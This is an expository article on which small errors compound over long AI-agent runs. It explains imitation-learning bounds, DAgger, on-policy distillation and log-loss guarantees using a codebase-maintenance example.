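# Which small errors compound over long agent horizons and which stay bounded

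## What it means for an error to compound or stay bounded

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by taking one action after another, checking the result of each before choosing the next. Some agents now run for thousands of steps, and even a very good one will make occasional errors in a run that long. How the task turns out depends on how each error affects later steps. Errors compound when earlier ones make later ones larger or more harmful, so that the total loss grows faster than in proportion to the length of the task. An error stays bounded when the deviation it causes remains under a fixed ceiling however long the agent runs. The ceiling can be high, so an agent that always writes mediocre code, but never worse, still has bounded error.

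Several fields have studied which errors compound, mostly independently: imitation learning (training a system to copy an expert), control theory, planning with learned simulators, the theory of self-modifying agents and, more recently, the engineering of agents built on language models. Their answers conflict, partly because the fields study different errors and measure them in different units, though some of the disagreement is real.

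### A month of maintaining code

Suppose a language-model agent is in charge of a company's codebase for a month. This is a realistic example. Lin's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes running agents for weeks, with hundreds working at once on a single project and writing over a million lines of code.

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives textbook definitions. At each step the agent observes a state (the files, the latest test results, the open bug reports) and picks an action, such as editing a function or merging a change. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that scores the step. Say the agent earns one point for every step that leaves the product working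 for its users. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps the agent must get through, which is about 3,000 for a month at a hundred actions a day. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns against confusing the horizon with context length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once. A model with a short context can still work through a long task if the software around it keeps summarising.

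Points today can cost points later, so the agent also needs a forecast. The value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward under a given policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of a point now, and if each step earns at most one point, no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points. Discounting therefore acts as a soft horizon, since rewards far in the future add little to a state's value. A hurried patch may earn a point now but lower the value of the codebase by reducing later rewards.

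Finally, the agent has a world model, which it uses to predict what the environment will do next. In some agents this is a separate learned simulator. In a language-model agent it is usually implicit, and shows up in expectations such as "if I change this function, the billing tests will still pass".

### Four kinds of error

The agent can make four kinds of error. It makes a policy error when it chooses a worse action than an expert would have, for instance by writing a tax rate directly into the code where a senior engineer would have added a setting. It makes a value-estimate error when, for example, it expects a quick patch to save time overall but the patch leads to three days of extra work the following week. It makes a world-model error when it wrongly predicts what will happen next, as when it deletes a function that looks unused and a nightly job that calls the function crashes.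 An objective error is a mistake in the stated goal. If the instructions count a job as done when the tests pass, but the owners want software that works for customers, even an agent that predicts perfectly will do the wrong thing.

All four kinds of error can lead to the same bad edit, and it may be impossible to tell from the edit alone which one occurred. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) includes an example in which an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The tool first handles only Python, but later instructions add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the first version has to keep rewriting it. An expert would have written something extensible, so this is a policy error. But the agent might have made it because it underrated the future cost (a value-estimate error) or because it didn't foresee that the requirements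 would widen (a world-model error).

Separating the kinds of error is useful because they may grow at different rates. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) draw a similar distinction between an ε-optimizer, whose choices lose at most ε of expected discounted value compared with the best choice, and agents that choose perfectly but have the wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor. In their worst-case model, only the ε-optimizer's loss grows over time when the agent can rewrite itself. They have no separate category for value-estimate error, so a bad forecast would count as a bad choice.

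### When a deviation grows

Write e(t) for the distance, after t steps, between the actual codebase and the one a competent maintainer would have produced. Hours of repair work would do as a measure. At each step the agent adds a fresh deviation of at most ε, and the surroundings multiply whatever deviation was already there by some factor L. In the worst case,

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε

If the codebase starts out perfect, the deviation is ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After n steps it is ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which equals ε(1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L) when L ≠ 1 and nε when L = 1.

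| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 10ε | 10ε |
| 0.99 | 9.6ε | 63ε | 100ε |
| 1 | 10ε | 100ε | 1,000ε |
| 1.01 | 10.5ε | 170ε | 2.1 million ε |
| 1.1 | 16ε | 138,000ε | 2.5 × 10⁴² ε |

The agent is equally careless in every row. With L = 0.9 the surroundings erase a tenth of the accumulated deviation at each step, and the total levels off where erasure balances new error, at ε/(1 − L) = 10ε. With L = 1 nothing fades and nothing spreads. With L = 1.1 the first few slips dominate: the first ten of a hundred account for over 60 percent of the final 138,000ε. (The bottom-right figure has no physical meaning. A codebase cannot be worse than useless, so real growth stops at total failure.)

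In the codebase, a test suite or reviewer that catches yesterday's bug pushes L below 1. A typo in a document that nobody reads has L = 1, because it stays but does no further harm. L rises above 1 when other code depends on the mistake, because every new function that calls the faulty one adds to the eventual repair work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern in agents generally, where later steps reuse a wrong table, a cached schema or a misdiagnosis as if it were correct, and the output is internally consistent but wrong.

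Versions of this recursion appear across the literature. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for world models that run several steps ahead on their own predictions. Their L is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the distance between two starting points, and their upper bound is exact when the model is linear and deterministic. Control theorists call a system stable when the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step, which gives the same sum and an upper bound proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct two systems and two experts such that each expert keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other's. L therefore depends on both the agent and its environment,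 so a forgiving environment alone does not guarantee that errors stay bounded.

The algebra also doesn't determine the value of L, which has to be measured. Two papers on language models reach different results because they start from different values. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) treats factors above 1 as typical of complex generative tasks and derives geometric growth. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) takes 0.7 as a typical factor, at which an error's influence falls to about 4 percent of its original size in nine steps, and derives a bound.

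*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how far the word-by-word predictions of several open models strayed from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger reference model, over the course of a conversation. The researchers then fitted the change in drift at each turn against its current level. Larger drift went with smaller or negative changes, which corresponds to L < 1. For one small model, the estimated resting level of drift fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the goal. This is evidence of damping, but the conversations ran to only about ten turns. In the table, L = 0.99 and L = 1.01 are nearly indistinguishable after 10 steps, but after 1,000 the error has levelled off for L = 0.99 and passed two million for L = 1.01. Short, noisy series also tend to show an apparent pull back towards the average even where none exists.

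The recursion is pessimistic in assuming that every slip pushes in the same direction. If slips point in random directions, they partly cancel, and with L = 1 the typical deviation after 100 steps is √100 ε = 10ε rather than 100ε.

### Three units that look like one

"The error compounds" can refer to distance from the intended state, total reward lost, or the chance of a flawless run. These measures can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose the codebase agent makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and each mistake loses one point of reward before someone repairs it. Over 3,000 steps, the agent makes about three mistakes and loses about 0.1 percent of the available reward, but its chance of making no mistakes is only about 5 percent.

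*SlopCodeBench* shows the same gap in practice. Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend their own code across 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests at 66.8 percent of checkpoints, but passed every test, including those inherited from earlier checkpoints, at only 14.8 percent. No agent completed a whole problem without a failure. Code can also move far from where it should be without much loss of reward. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions, rose in 77 percent of runs, while the pass rate on more exhaustive tests of new features fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 percent between the start and end of a problem.

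Even within a single unit, the choice of scale can change the apparent law. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from a standard bound for an agent that copies an expert. If R is the most reward a whole run can earn and p is the agent's error rate per step on the expert's own states, then, up to a constant factor,

reward lost ≤ R × H × p

An agent has H chances to make an error, each with probability p, and in the worst case an error loses all the remaining reward. The expected loss is therefore at most pHR, where R is the total reward available. If each step is worth up to one point, then R = H and the bound grows as H². If the completed task is worth one point in total, then R = 1 and the bound grows as H. For the same agent and task, with p = 0.0001, going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the bound from 1 point to 100 on the per-step scale, but only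 from 1 percent to 10 percent as a share of the available reward.

Foster and colleagues therefore keep R separate from H, so that the scoring cannot hide an effect of the horizon. *Open Problem* (2018) had raised the related puzzle that long horizons seem hard, yet the best guarantees in one branch of reinforcement learning theory depended on them only superficially. Rescaling can remove one factor of H from a bound, which turns quadratic growth into linear growth, but 1.1ᴴ divided by H is still exponential. Rescaling may therefore explain part of a disagreement over whether a bound grows as H² or H, but not a disagreement over whether L exceeds 1.

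### The competing views

Five positions recur in the literature.

- Imitation errors compound: an agent that learned from recordings of an expert drifts into situations the recordings never covered and errs more there, unless the expert is on hand to correct it.
- Good imitation does not compound: with the right training method and a fixed range of total reward, the horizon drops out of the guarantee, although continuous physical control can break it.
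- World-model errors are the main danger, because an agent that plans by simulation feeds its predictions back into its predictions.
- Value errors are the main danger, because an agent that always picks the highest-valued option tends to pick the ones it overrates.
- Optimisation errors are the main danger once an agent can rewrite itself, since each imperfect choice may produce a worse chooser.

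These positions conflict less than they seem to, since several are theorems about different settings. As accounts of real agents, they differ first on whether failure rates are constant. If every step carries the same independent risk of failure, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the per-step failure rate is enough to describe the agent. Chen and colleagues treat this as a useful null model but find that measured behaviour departs from it.

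Whether errors compound also depends on what an agent does after its first mistake. L is below 1 if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes and at least 1 if it builds on them, regardless of its error rate before the first mistake.

Which kind of error limits real work also depends on how far ahead the agent plans and whether its instructions reward the right thing. Even if world-model errors provably grow exponentially, they matter little to the owner of the codebase when the agent never plans more than two steps ahead. An agent whose policy errors provably stay bounded can still do the wrong work if its instructions rewarded the wrong thing from the start.

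## The case that imitation errors compound unless an expert corrects them

Suppose the company trains its codebase agent on recordings of its best engineer. Each recording pairs a state with the action the engineer took, and the agent learns to predict the action from the state, as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. It needs no reward signal and no access to the engineer once the recordings exist.

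Good engineers seldom leave a half-finished database migration in the main branch, so recordings of their work contain few examples of how to clean one up. When an agent trained on those recordings eventually leaves one there, it is in a state it has hardly seen and is more likely to make another mistake. This is covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions lead it into situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, and that assumption fails as soon as an imitator starts acting.

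*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a driving game. Researchers recorded a person steering and fitted a linear rule from the screen image to the steering angle. The controller soon drove off the road. The usual explanations didn't fit, because a linear rule was adequate for the task, the error on held-out images was close to the training error, and more recordings did not help. The rule predicted the person's steering well as long as the person was driving.

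### Where the extra factor of H comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic form of the bound that Foster and colleagues start from. If each step earns between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's error rate per step on the expert's own states, then

expert's total reward − learner's total reward ≤ εH²

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. Until then it has followed the expert's path, so ε describes it correctly. From then on, assume the worst, which is that the learner never gets back on track and earns nothing for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

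Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹

This sum has H terms, each at most εH, so it is at most εH². The extra factor of H comes from assuming that the learner loses all the remaining reward after its first error. This assumption is needed because ε was measured only on the expert's states and doesn't constrain how the learner behaves in other states.

Suppose a walker on a cliff path can earn one point for each of 100 steps and missteps with probability 0.01 at each one. If a misstep means falling into the sea, the walker earns the point for step t only if the first t steps were all correct, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over all 100 steps gives an expected total of about 63 points, a loss of about 37. On a flat path, where a misstep loses one point and the walker carries on, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point.

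| H | Loss on the flat path | Loss on the cliff path | εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cliff loss by 70, which is fairly close to quadratic growth. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 24, because by then the walker has almost certainly fallen and can't lose more than the total reward available. Loss therefore grows quadratically only while the horizon is short compared with 1/ε, and beyond that the walker loses most of the reward.

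The walker on the cliff makes a single mistake with serious consequences, but one mistake can also lead to more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. During training the previous item is always correct, and the program errs at rate ε. At run time the input is the program's own last output, so one error makes the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. For ε = 0.01 and 100 items, the formula gives about 29 wrong items, compared with the one expected from the training error rate.

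Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, separate the two factors using discounted reward, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. The first factor comes from covariate shift, because a small difference between the agent's actions and the expert's can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it becomes a difference in which states they visit. The second comes from the length of the task, because adding up the reward over those states contributes another 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, each factor is 100 and their product is 10,000.

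### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

If the problem is that the learner ends up in states without training data, one remedy is to collect data there. This is what Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011 with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
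3. The expert goes through the states the learner reached and records what they would have done in each. Nobody carries out these actions. They serve only as labels.
4. The new state–action pairs join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. The learner retrains on the whole dataset, and the procedure returns to step 2.

In the early rounds, the researchers can let the expert take some of the actions so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. At the end, they keep the policy that did best in validation. In the codebase example, the engineer would read the log of the agent's month of work, including the half-finished migration, and note what the agent should have done at each step. The next version of the agent would then be trained on examples of how to clean up.

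To see what this does to the bound, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and then hands over to the expert. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = H the learner does. Each time the handover moves one step later, the expected reward changes by the cost of a single learner action, taken in a state the learner reached, with the expert in charge afterwards. Adding up all H changes gives the whole gap between expert and learner:

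J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[ Q\*(sₜ, expert's action) − Q\*(sₜ, learner's action) ]

Here J is expected total reward, Q\*(s, a) is the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and letting the expert continue, and the states sₜ are the ones the learner visits. This identity is the performance difference lemma, due to Kakade and Langford (2002). It contains no worst-case assumption. A term is zero when the learner agrees with the expert, and otherwise it is at most μ, the recoverability, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits itself, then

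reward lost ≤ μεH

The lemma also applies to a cloned policy, but it requires a bound on ε over the states the learner visits, and cloning controls ε only on the states the expert visits. DAgger adds expert labels on the learner's states to control ε there.

On the flat path μ = 1, and the bound is 1 point. On the cliff μ = 100, and the bound is 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100 points, which is εH² again. DAgger has no advantage there, because the expert cannot help a walker who is already falling. Rajaraman and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, even an algorithm that can question the expert during its own runs cannot guarantee a loss below the order of |S|H²/N after N runs, where |S| is the number of possible states. Behaviour cloning with a deterministic expert already achieves that rate. DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable,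 and Foster and colleagues show that cloning with a suitable training loss can often match it even when they are.

Real tasks differ in how recoverable they are. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies the lemma to a model that writes a program, sees the test results and tries again. Whatever the model submitted before, it can submit a correct program next, so a wrong attempt does little lasting harm and the bound is linear in the number of turns. Mistakes are harder to recover from during a month of maintaining a live codebase. Because μ is a maximum over all states and actions, one command that irreversibly deletes customer data makes it large even if every other mistake is easy to fix. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem for safety-critical tasks in general in *How to Guide Your Learner*.

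The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, and Ross and colleagues prove only that at least one of the resulting policies is good. Their ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. This may be higher than the error from cloning, because a learner that can copy the expert on a clean codebase may be too simple to copy the expert on a messy one too. Bagnell writes that either the prediction problem becomes too hard to solve or the procedure finds a policy that makes about εH mistakes.

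### The driving and game experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller chose the steering angle five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round of training added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because most of the expert's laps looked alike and none showed how to recover. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

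This is strong evidence for covariate shift, but the setting suits DAgger. When the kart falls, the game puts it back in the middle of the track, so even the worst mistake causes only one fall and a little lost time. Because of this reset, μ in the bound is already small.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state. DAgger's best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. The cloned policy did much worse because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of what to do when standing right next to one.

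The third test was handwriting recognition. The program read each word letter by letter, using its last guess as a clue to the next letter. Reading each letter separately gave 82 percent accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an added input raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The gain is small, as one would expect when only one input feature depends on the program's earlier output and the rest come from the image.

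Liu and colleagues later compared the methods on tasks that differ in how easily an agent can recover from mistakes. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, DAgger scored 366 and plain cloning 376. They attribute DAgger's lower score to the risk-sensitive setting, where a mistake can be too costly to undo. Across six Atari games, cloning collapsed in most and DAgger beat the other established methods. They suggest this is probably because most states in those games are recoverable. They inferred recoverability from the type of task and did not measure μ, so the results support the theory but do not really test it.

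### Successors

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, so steering slightly too far left counts the same in the middle of the road as at the edge of a cliff. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, trains on the consequences of errors instead. The learner acts up to a random step and tries some action, then the expert finishes the task, and the expert's performance from there becomes the training signal. This estimates the terms of the performance difference lemma directly, but it takes a lot of expert effort because the expert has to complete a run for each data point.

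People are also bad at labelling actions they don't carry out. A driver who calls out steering angles while a learner steers gets no feedback from the car, so the labels get worse, and the learner may crash. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the person watch and take over whenever they judge it necessary, and the learner trains on what the person does while in control.

DART, by Laskey and colleagues (2017), keeps the learner out of data collection. It adds noise to the expert's controls during the demonstrations, so the expert constantly has to correct small deviations and the recordings include these recoveries. DART tunes the noise to resemble the trained learner's errors. This is feasible for a steering angle, but it's much harder to see what noise would resemble a misdiagnosed bug.

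### On-policy distillation for language models

Distillation means training one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the standard form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the actions. At run time, the student continues its own text, including any flaws. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) identifies this as the compounding problem from the DAgger paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the problem gets worse over long agent runs.

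On-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher score it. In a common version, the score for each token is

log(student's probability of the token) − log(teacher's probability of the token)

and training pushes the average down. A token that the student favoured and the teacher considers unlikely gets a large penalty. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration, since in both methods the teacher evaluates states that the student reached.

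McKay reports an early result in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*: the lab's maths model reached 70 percent on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, which typically gives one score per attempt. The result shows that feedback on every token takes little compute, but it gives little evidence of how much covariate shift on-policy distillation removes. By 2026 developers were using the method to train frontier models.

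More recently, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) argued in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* that correcting single tokens does not reliably bring a student model back to the teacher's line of reasoning. About 30 percent of the tokens with high loss occurred where the two models barely diverged, and many of these differed only in wording. Where the models did diverge, the failure tended to unfold over several tokens, so correcting one was not enough. Ignoring the harmless tokens raised average accuracy from 47.8 to 48.2 percent, and spreading the guidance over the tokens that follow a real divergence raised it to 52.2 percent. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the gain was from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, or one more problem solved.

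*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests the compounding explanation on agent tasks. Several recent methods assume that the student's mistakes carry it so far off course that the teacher's scores become noise, so they shorten the student's runs or hand some turns to the teacher. The researchers had the teacher take over from late states where an untrained student disagreed with it most, which is an experimental version of the handover in the performance difference lemma. The teacher could often recover and finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same states. The problem therefore seems to be the scoring. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the labels show what the expert would do, and token-by-token scores on the student's text may not show that.

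### What an expert costs

The standard objection is that labeling takes a lot of the expert's time. For the kart, 1,000 labels at five per second cover a lap of just over three minutes. The codebase agent takes 3,000 steps in a month. If the engineer needs a minute to judge each step, one round of DAgger takes 50 hours, and 20 rounds take 1,000 hours.

Proponents answer that the expert needn't label everything. In *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the learner asks only about selected states. In Liu and colleagues' own method, AdapMen, the expert steps in only when the loss from the learner's action would exceed a set threshold. AdapMen scored 497 in MetaDrive, well above both DAgger and cloning, and used fewer expert actions than DAgger. But it needs an estimate of the loss from each action, and its score fell to 397 when that estimate was learned from five expert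 runs. HG-DAgger, which lets a person decide when to step in, did only slightly better than cloning with a human driver as the expert. That test apparently used a single driver, so the result is suggestive at most.

A second answer is to use an expert that isn't a person. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) uses a safe but slow controller to label states for a fast neural network to imitate. The Mario planner and the teacher in distillation are also programs, so labeling takes computing time but no human attention. This probably explains why DAgger's idea has spread furthest in language models.

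It may also be possible to keep imitation errors from compounding without expert corrections, so the phrase "unless an expert corrects them" is a little too strong. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner with only recorded demonstrations can reduce the upper bound on its loss to the order of |S|H³ᐟ²/N if it knows exactly how its environment responds to actions. Xu and colleagues show that adversarial imitation, which trains the learner to visit the same states as the expert, also avoids the extra horizon factor. In practice, however, the alternative has been fragile. Liu and colleagues point out that the error in the adversarial bound is harder to make small than the error in the cloning bound, and the adversarial method they tested scored only 66 in MetaDrive.

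The most capable language models may have no stronger teacher to learn from. One workaround is to use a copy of the model as the teacher and give it extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five models that reason at length before answering, and accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17 percent in relative terms. A plausible reason is that a teacher that has seen the solution has little need to check its work or backtrack, while the student, which hasn't seen it, still needs to do both.

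## The case that good imitation does not compound, and where it fails

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate for the learner. It doesn't show whether a sensible learner, trained on N recordings of an expert, would learn a policy that loses εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single recording in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show their bound was tight. They therefore asked how much reward a learner must lose in the hardest environment, as a function of N and H.

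With |S| possible states, cloning achieves the |S|H²/N rate, and querying the expert can't improve it. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain where this rate comes from in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. In the hardest environment, the learner has about an |S|/N chance at each step of being in a state where it has never seen what the expert does. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point at every later step. By step t, the chance that it has already gone wrong is about |S|t/N, and summing this over all H steps gives |S|H²/N, up to a constant. Querying the expert doesn't help because the learner goes wrong in states that it never reached during training.

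A learner that knows its environment exactly can recover from its mistakes, which lowers the exponent of H to 3/2. It can copy the expert in states the recordings cover and, in all other states, choose actions that lead back towards those the expert visits. The 2021 proof shows that no method can improve on this exponent when there are three or more states. At H = 3,000, H³ᐟ² is about 55 times smaller than H². However, the codebase agent, like most agents, has no exact model of its environment.

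### Scoring whole runs

These H² results allow the expert to follow a different rule at every step. The engineer's response to a failing test at step 10 then gives the learner no information about how to handle the same failing test at step 11, so the learner must learn H separate rules from the same N recordings. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, instead applies the same weights at step 10 and step 3,000, so every step of every recording helps to train it. Foster and colleagues worked out how sharing parameters across steps affects the bound.

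They study behaviour cloning with the log-loss, which is also the standard loss for training language models. For each recorded action the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took. The loss is 0 if the policy was certain of the right action, 0.69 if p = 0.5 and 4.6 if p = 0.01. Over a whole run, the losses add up to

log(1/p₁) + log(1/p₂) + … + log(1/p_H) = log(1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H))

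The product on the right is the probability that the policy would choose every one of the expert's actions in that run. So although the log-loss looks like a step-by-step score, minimising it fits the probabilities of whole runs. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from. If Π contains the expert's own policy, a standard theorem about this kind of fitting gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

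D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the set. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's, which is 0 if the two produce the same runs with the same probabilities and 2 if they have no runs in common. The bound doesn't contain H.

The remaining step is to turn this distance into lost reward. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, and let q be the probability that the learner disagrees with it at least once during a run. If the learner never disagrees, it earns what the expert would have earned, and otherwise it loses at most R, the most a run can earn. The expected loss is therefore at most R × q.

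The older argument ran into trouble at this point, because it measured errors on the expert's runs while the losses occur on the learner's. For q this makes no difference. Until the first disagreement the learner and the expert are in the same states, so the chance that a disagreement ever occurs is the same whichever of them is acting. Since q is also at most 4D², the result is

reward lost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N

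For example, with a million candidate policies and 10,000 recordings, we can be 95 percent confident that the learner loses at most 1.4 percent of the available reward, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 3,000.

The factor of H disappears because the older bound combined two worst cases that can't occur together, a high error rate per step and a q that is H times that rate. After N recordings, the error rate per step can still be as high as about log|Π|/N, but only if the errors bunch in a few bad runs, and then q is no larger than that rate. If the errors are spread thinly, one to a run, almost every recording contains evidence against the policy and training will reject it. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in 10 percent of runs has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of matching 100 recordings perfectly, however long the recordings are.

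The horizon can come back through |Π|. In an environment with 1,000 states and two actions, a policy that applies one rule throughout consists of 1,000 choices. If the rule may differ at each of 3,000 steps, the policy consists of three million choices, and log|Π| is 3,000 times larger. Write c for log|Π| and c₁ for the same quantity when Π covers only a single step. For deterministic experts, the bounds (up to constants) are then:

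| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: the whole run earns at most R | Rc/N | HRc₁/N |
| Dense: each step earns up to one point, so R = H | Hc/N | H²c₁/N |

The H² in the bottom right matches the earlier result. With shared parameters and dense rewards, the loss grows only in proportion to H, so it doesn't compound and the share of reward lost stays the same. No method can do better in general. Foster and colleagues construct an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner can be forced to lose on the order of H/N points, even if it can query the expert and each mistake loses at most one point.

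DAgger keeps its theoretical advantage when each step has its own policy, because its bound replaces R with the recoverability μ. With shared parameters, its bound is μHc/N, which beats cloning only if each mistake loses much less than a point. DAgger can still help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one two-step example, the expert's first move is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the first move, but DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

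### Experiments with 50 to 500 steps

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used a trained network as the expert and trained a fresh network of the same design on recordings of its behavior. The shared design guaranteed that the learner could in principle represent the expert. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward didn't depend on the length of the run.

The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by controlling its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari game where the player scores by destroying enemies. As the horizon grew, the share of reward lost hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suspect it fell in BeamRider because longer recordings contain more data.

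In the text-generation task, a small transformer had to complete a string of brackets of three types, closing them all in the correct order. H was the number of symbols it had to write, and the transformer scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the loss did increase with H. It also increased slightly in a fourth task, steering a car around obstacles.

The researchers' explanation is that longer bracket problems are also harder, so the learner needs a richer set of policies and log|Π| grows. They found that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights grew with H in the bracket task and grew much less in the car task, which fits the theory, though weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity. This explanation also makes the theory less reassuring in practice, because if longer tasks usually call for more complex policies, imitators will do worse on them even though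 H doesn't appear in the bound. For example, maintaining code for a month probably requires kinds of decisions that never come up in an hour.

### Experts the learner cannot match

The fast 1/N rate depends on a deterministic expert. The engineer acts partly at random if they sometimes fix a bug at once and sometimes file it for later, for no visible reason. For such experts, the bound with dense rewards becomes roughly H√(log|Π|/N). Halving the loss then requires four times as many recordings rather than twice as many, and keeping it below a fixed number of points requires a number of recordings proportional to H² rather than H.

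Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can query the expert. The number of recordings needed grows quadratically. As a share of the available reward, the bound is √(log|Π|/N), with no H in it. The requirement falls back to H recordings if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount in either direction.

The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy matters more. Theorists call a problem realizable when this assumption holds and misspecified when it doesn't. It can fail because the engineer remembers a conversation that the agent has no record of, or because a small student model lacks the capacity to copy its teacher. If the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states, a learner that minimises the number of disagreements can lose on the order of RHε. With dense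 rewards this is again on the order of εH², and more recordings don't remove it.

The log-loss doesn't solve this problem. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct a case where some available model is within a squared distance of ε² from the expert, but next-token prediction produces a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, up to a ceiling. For ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000 tokens, those squared distances are 0.0001 and roughly 0.1. They also prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those used in online imitation, has the same weakness in the worst case.

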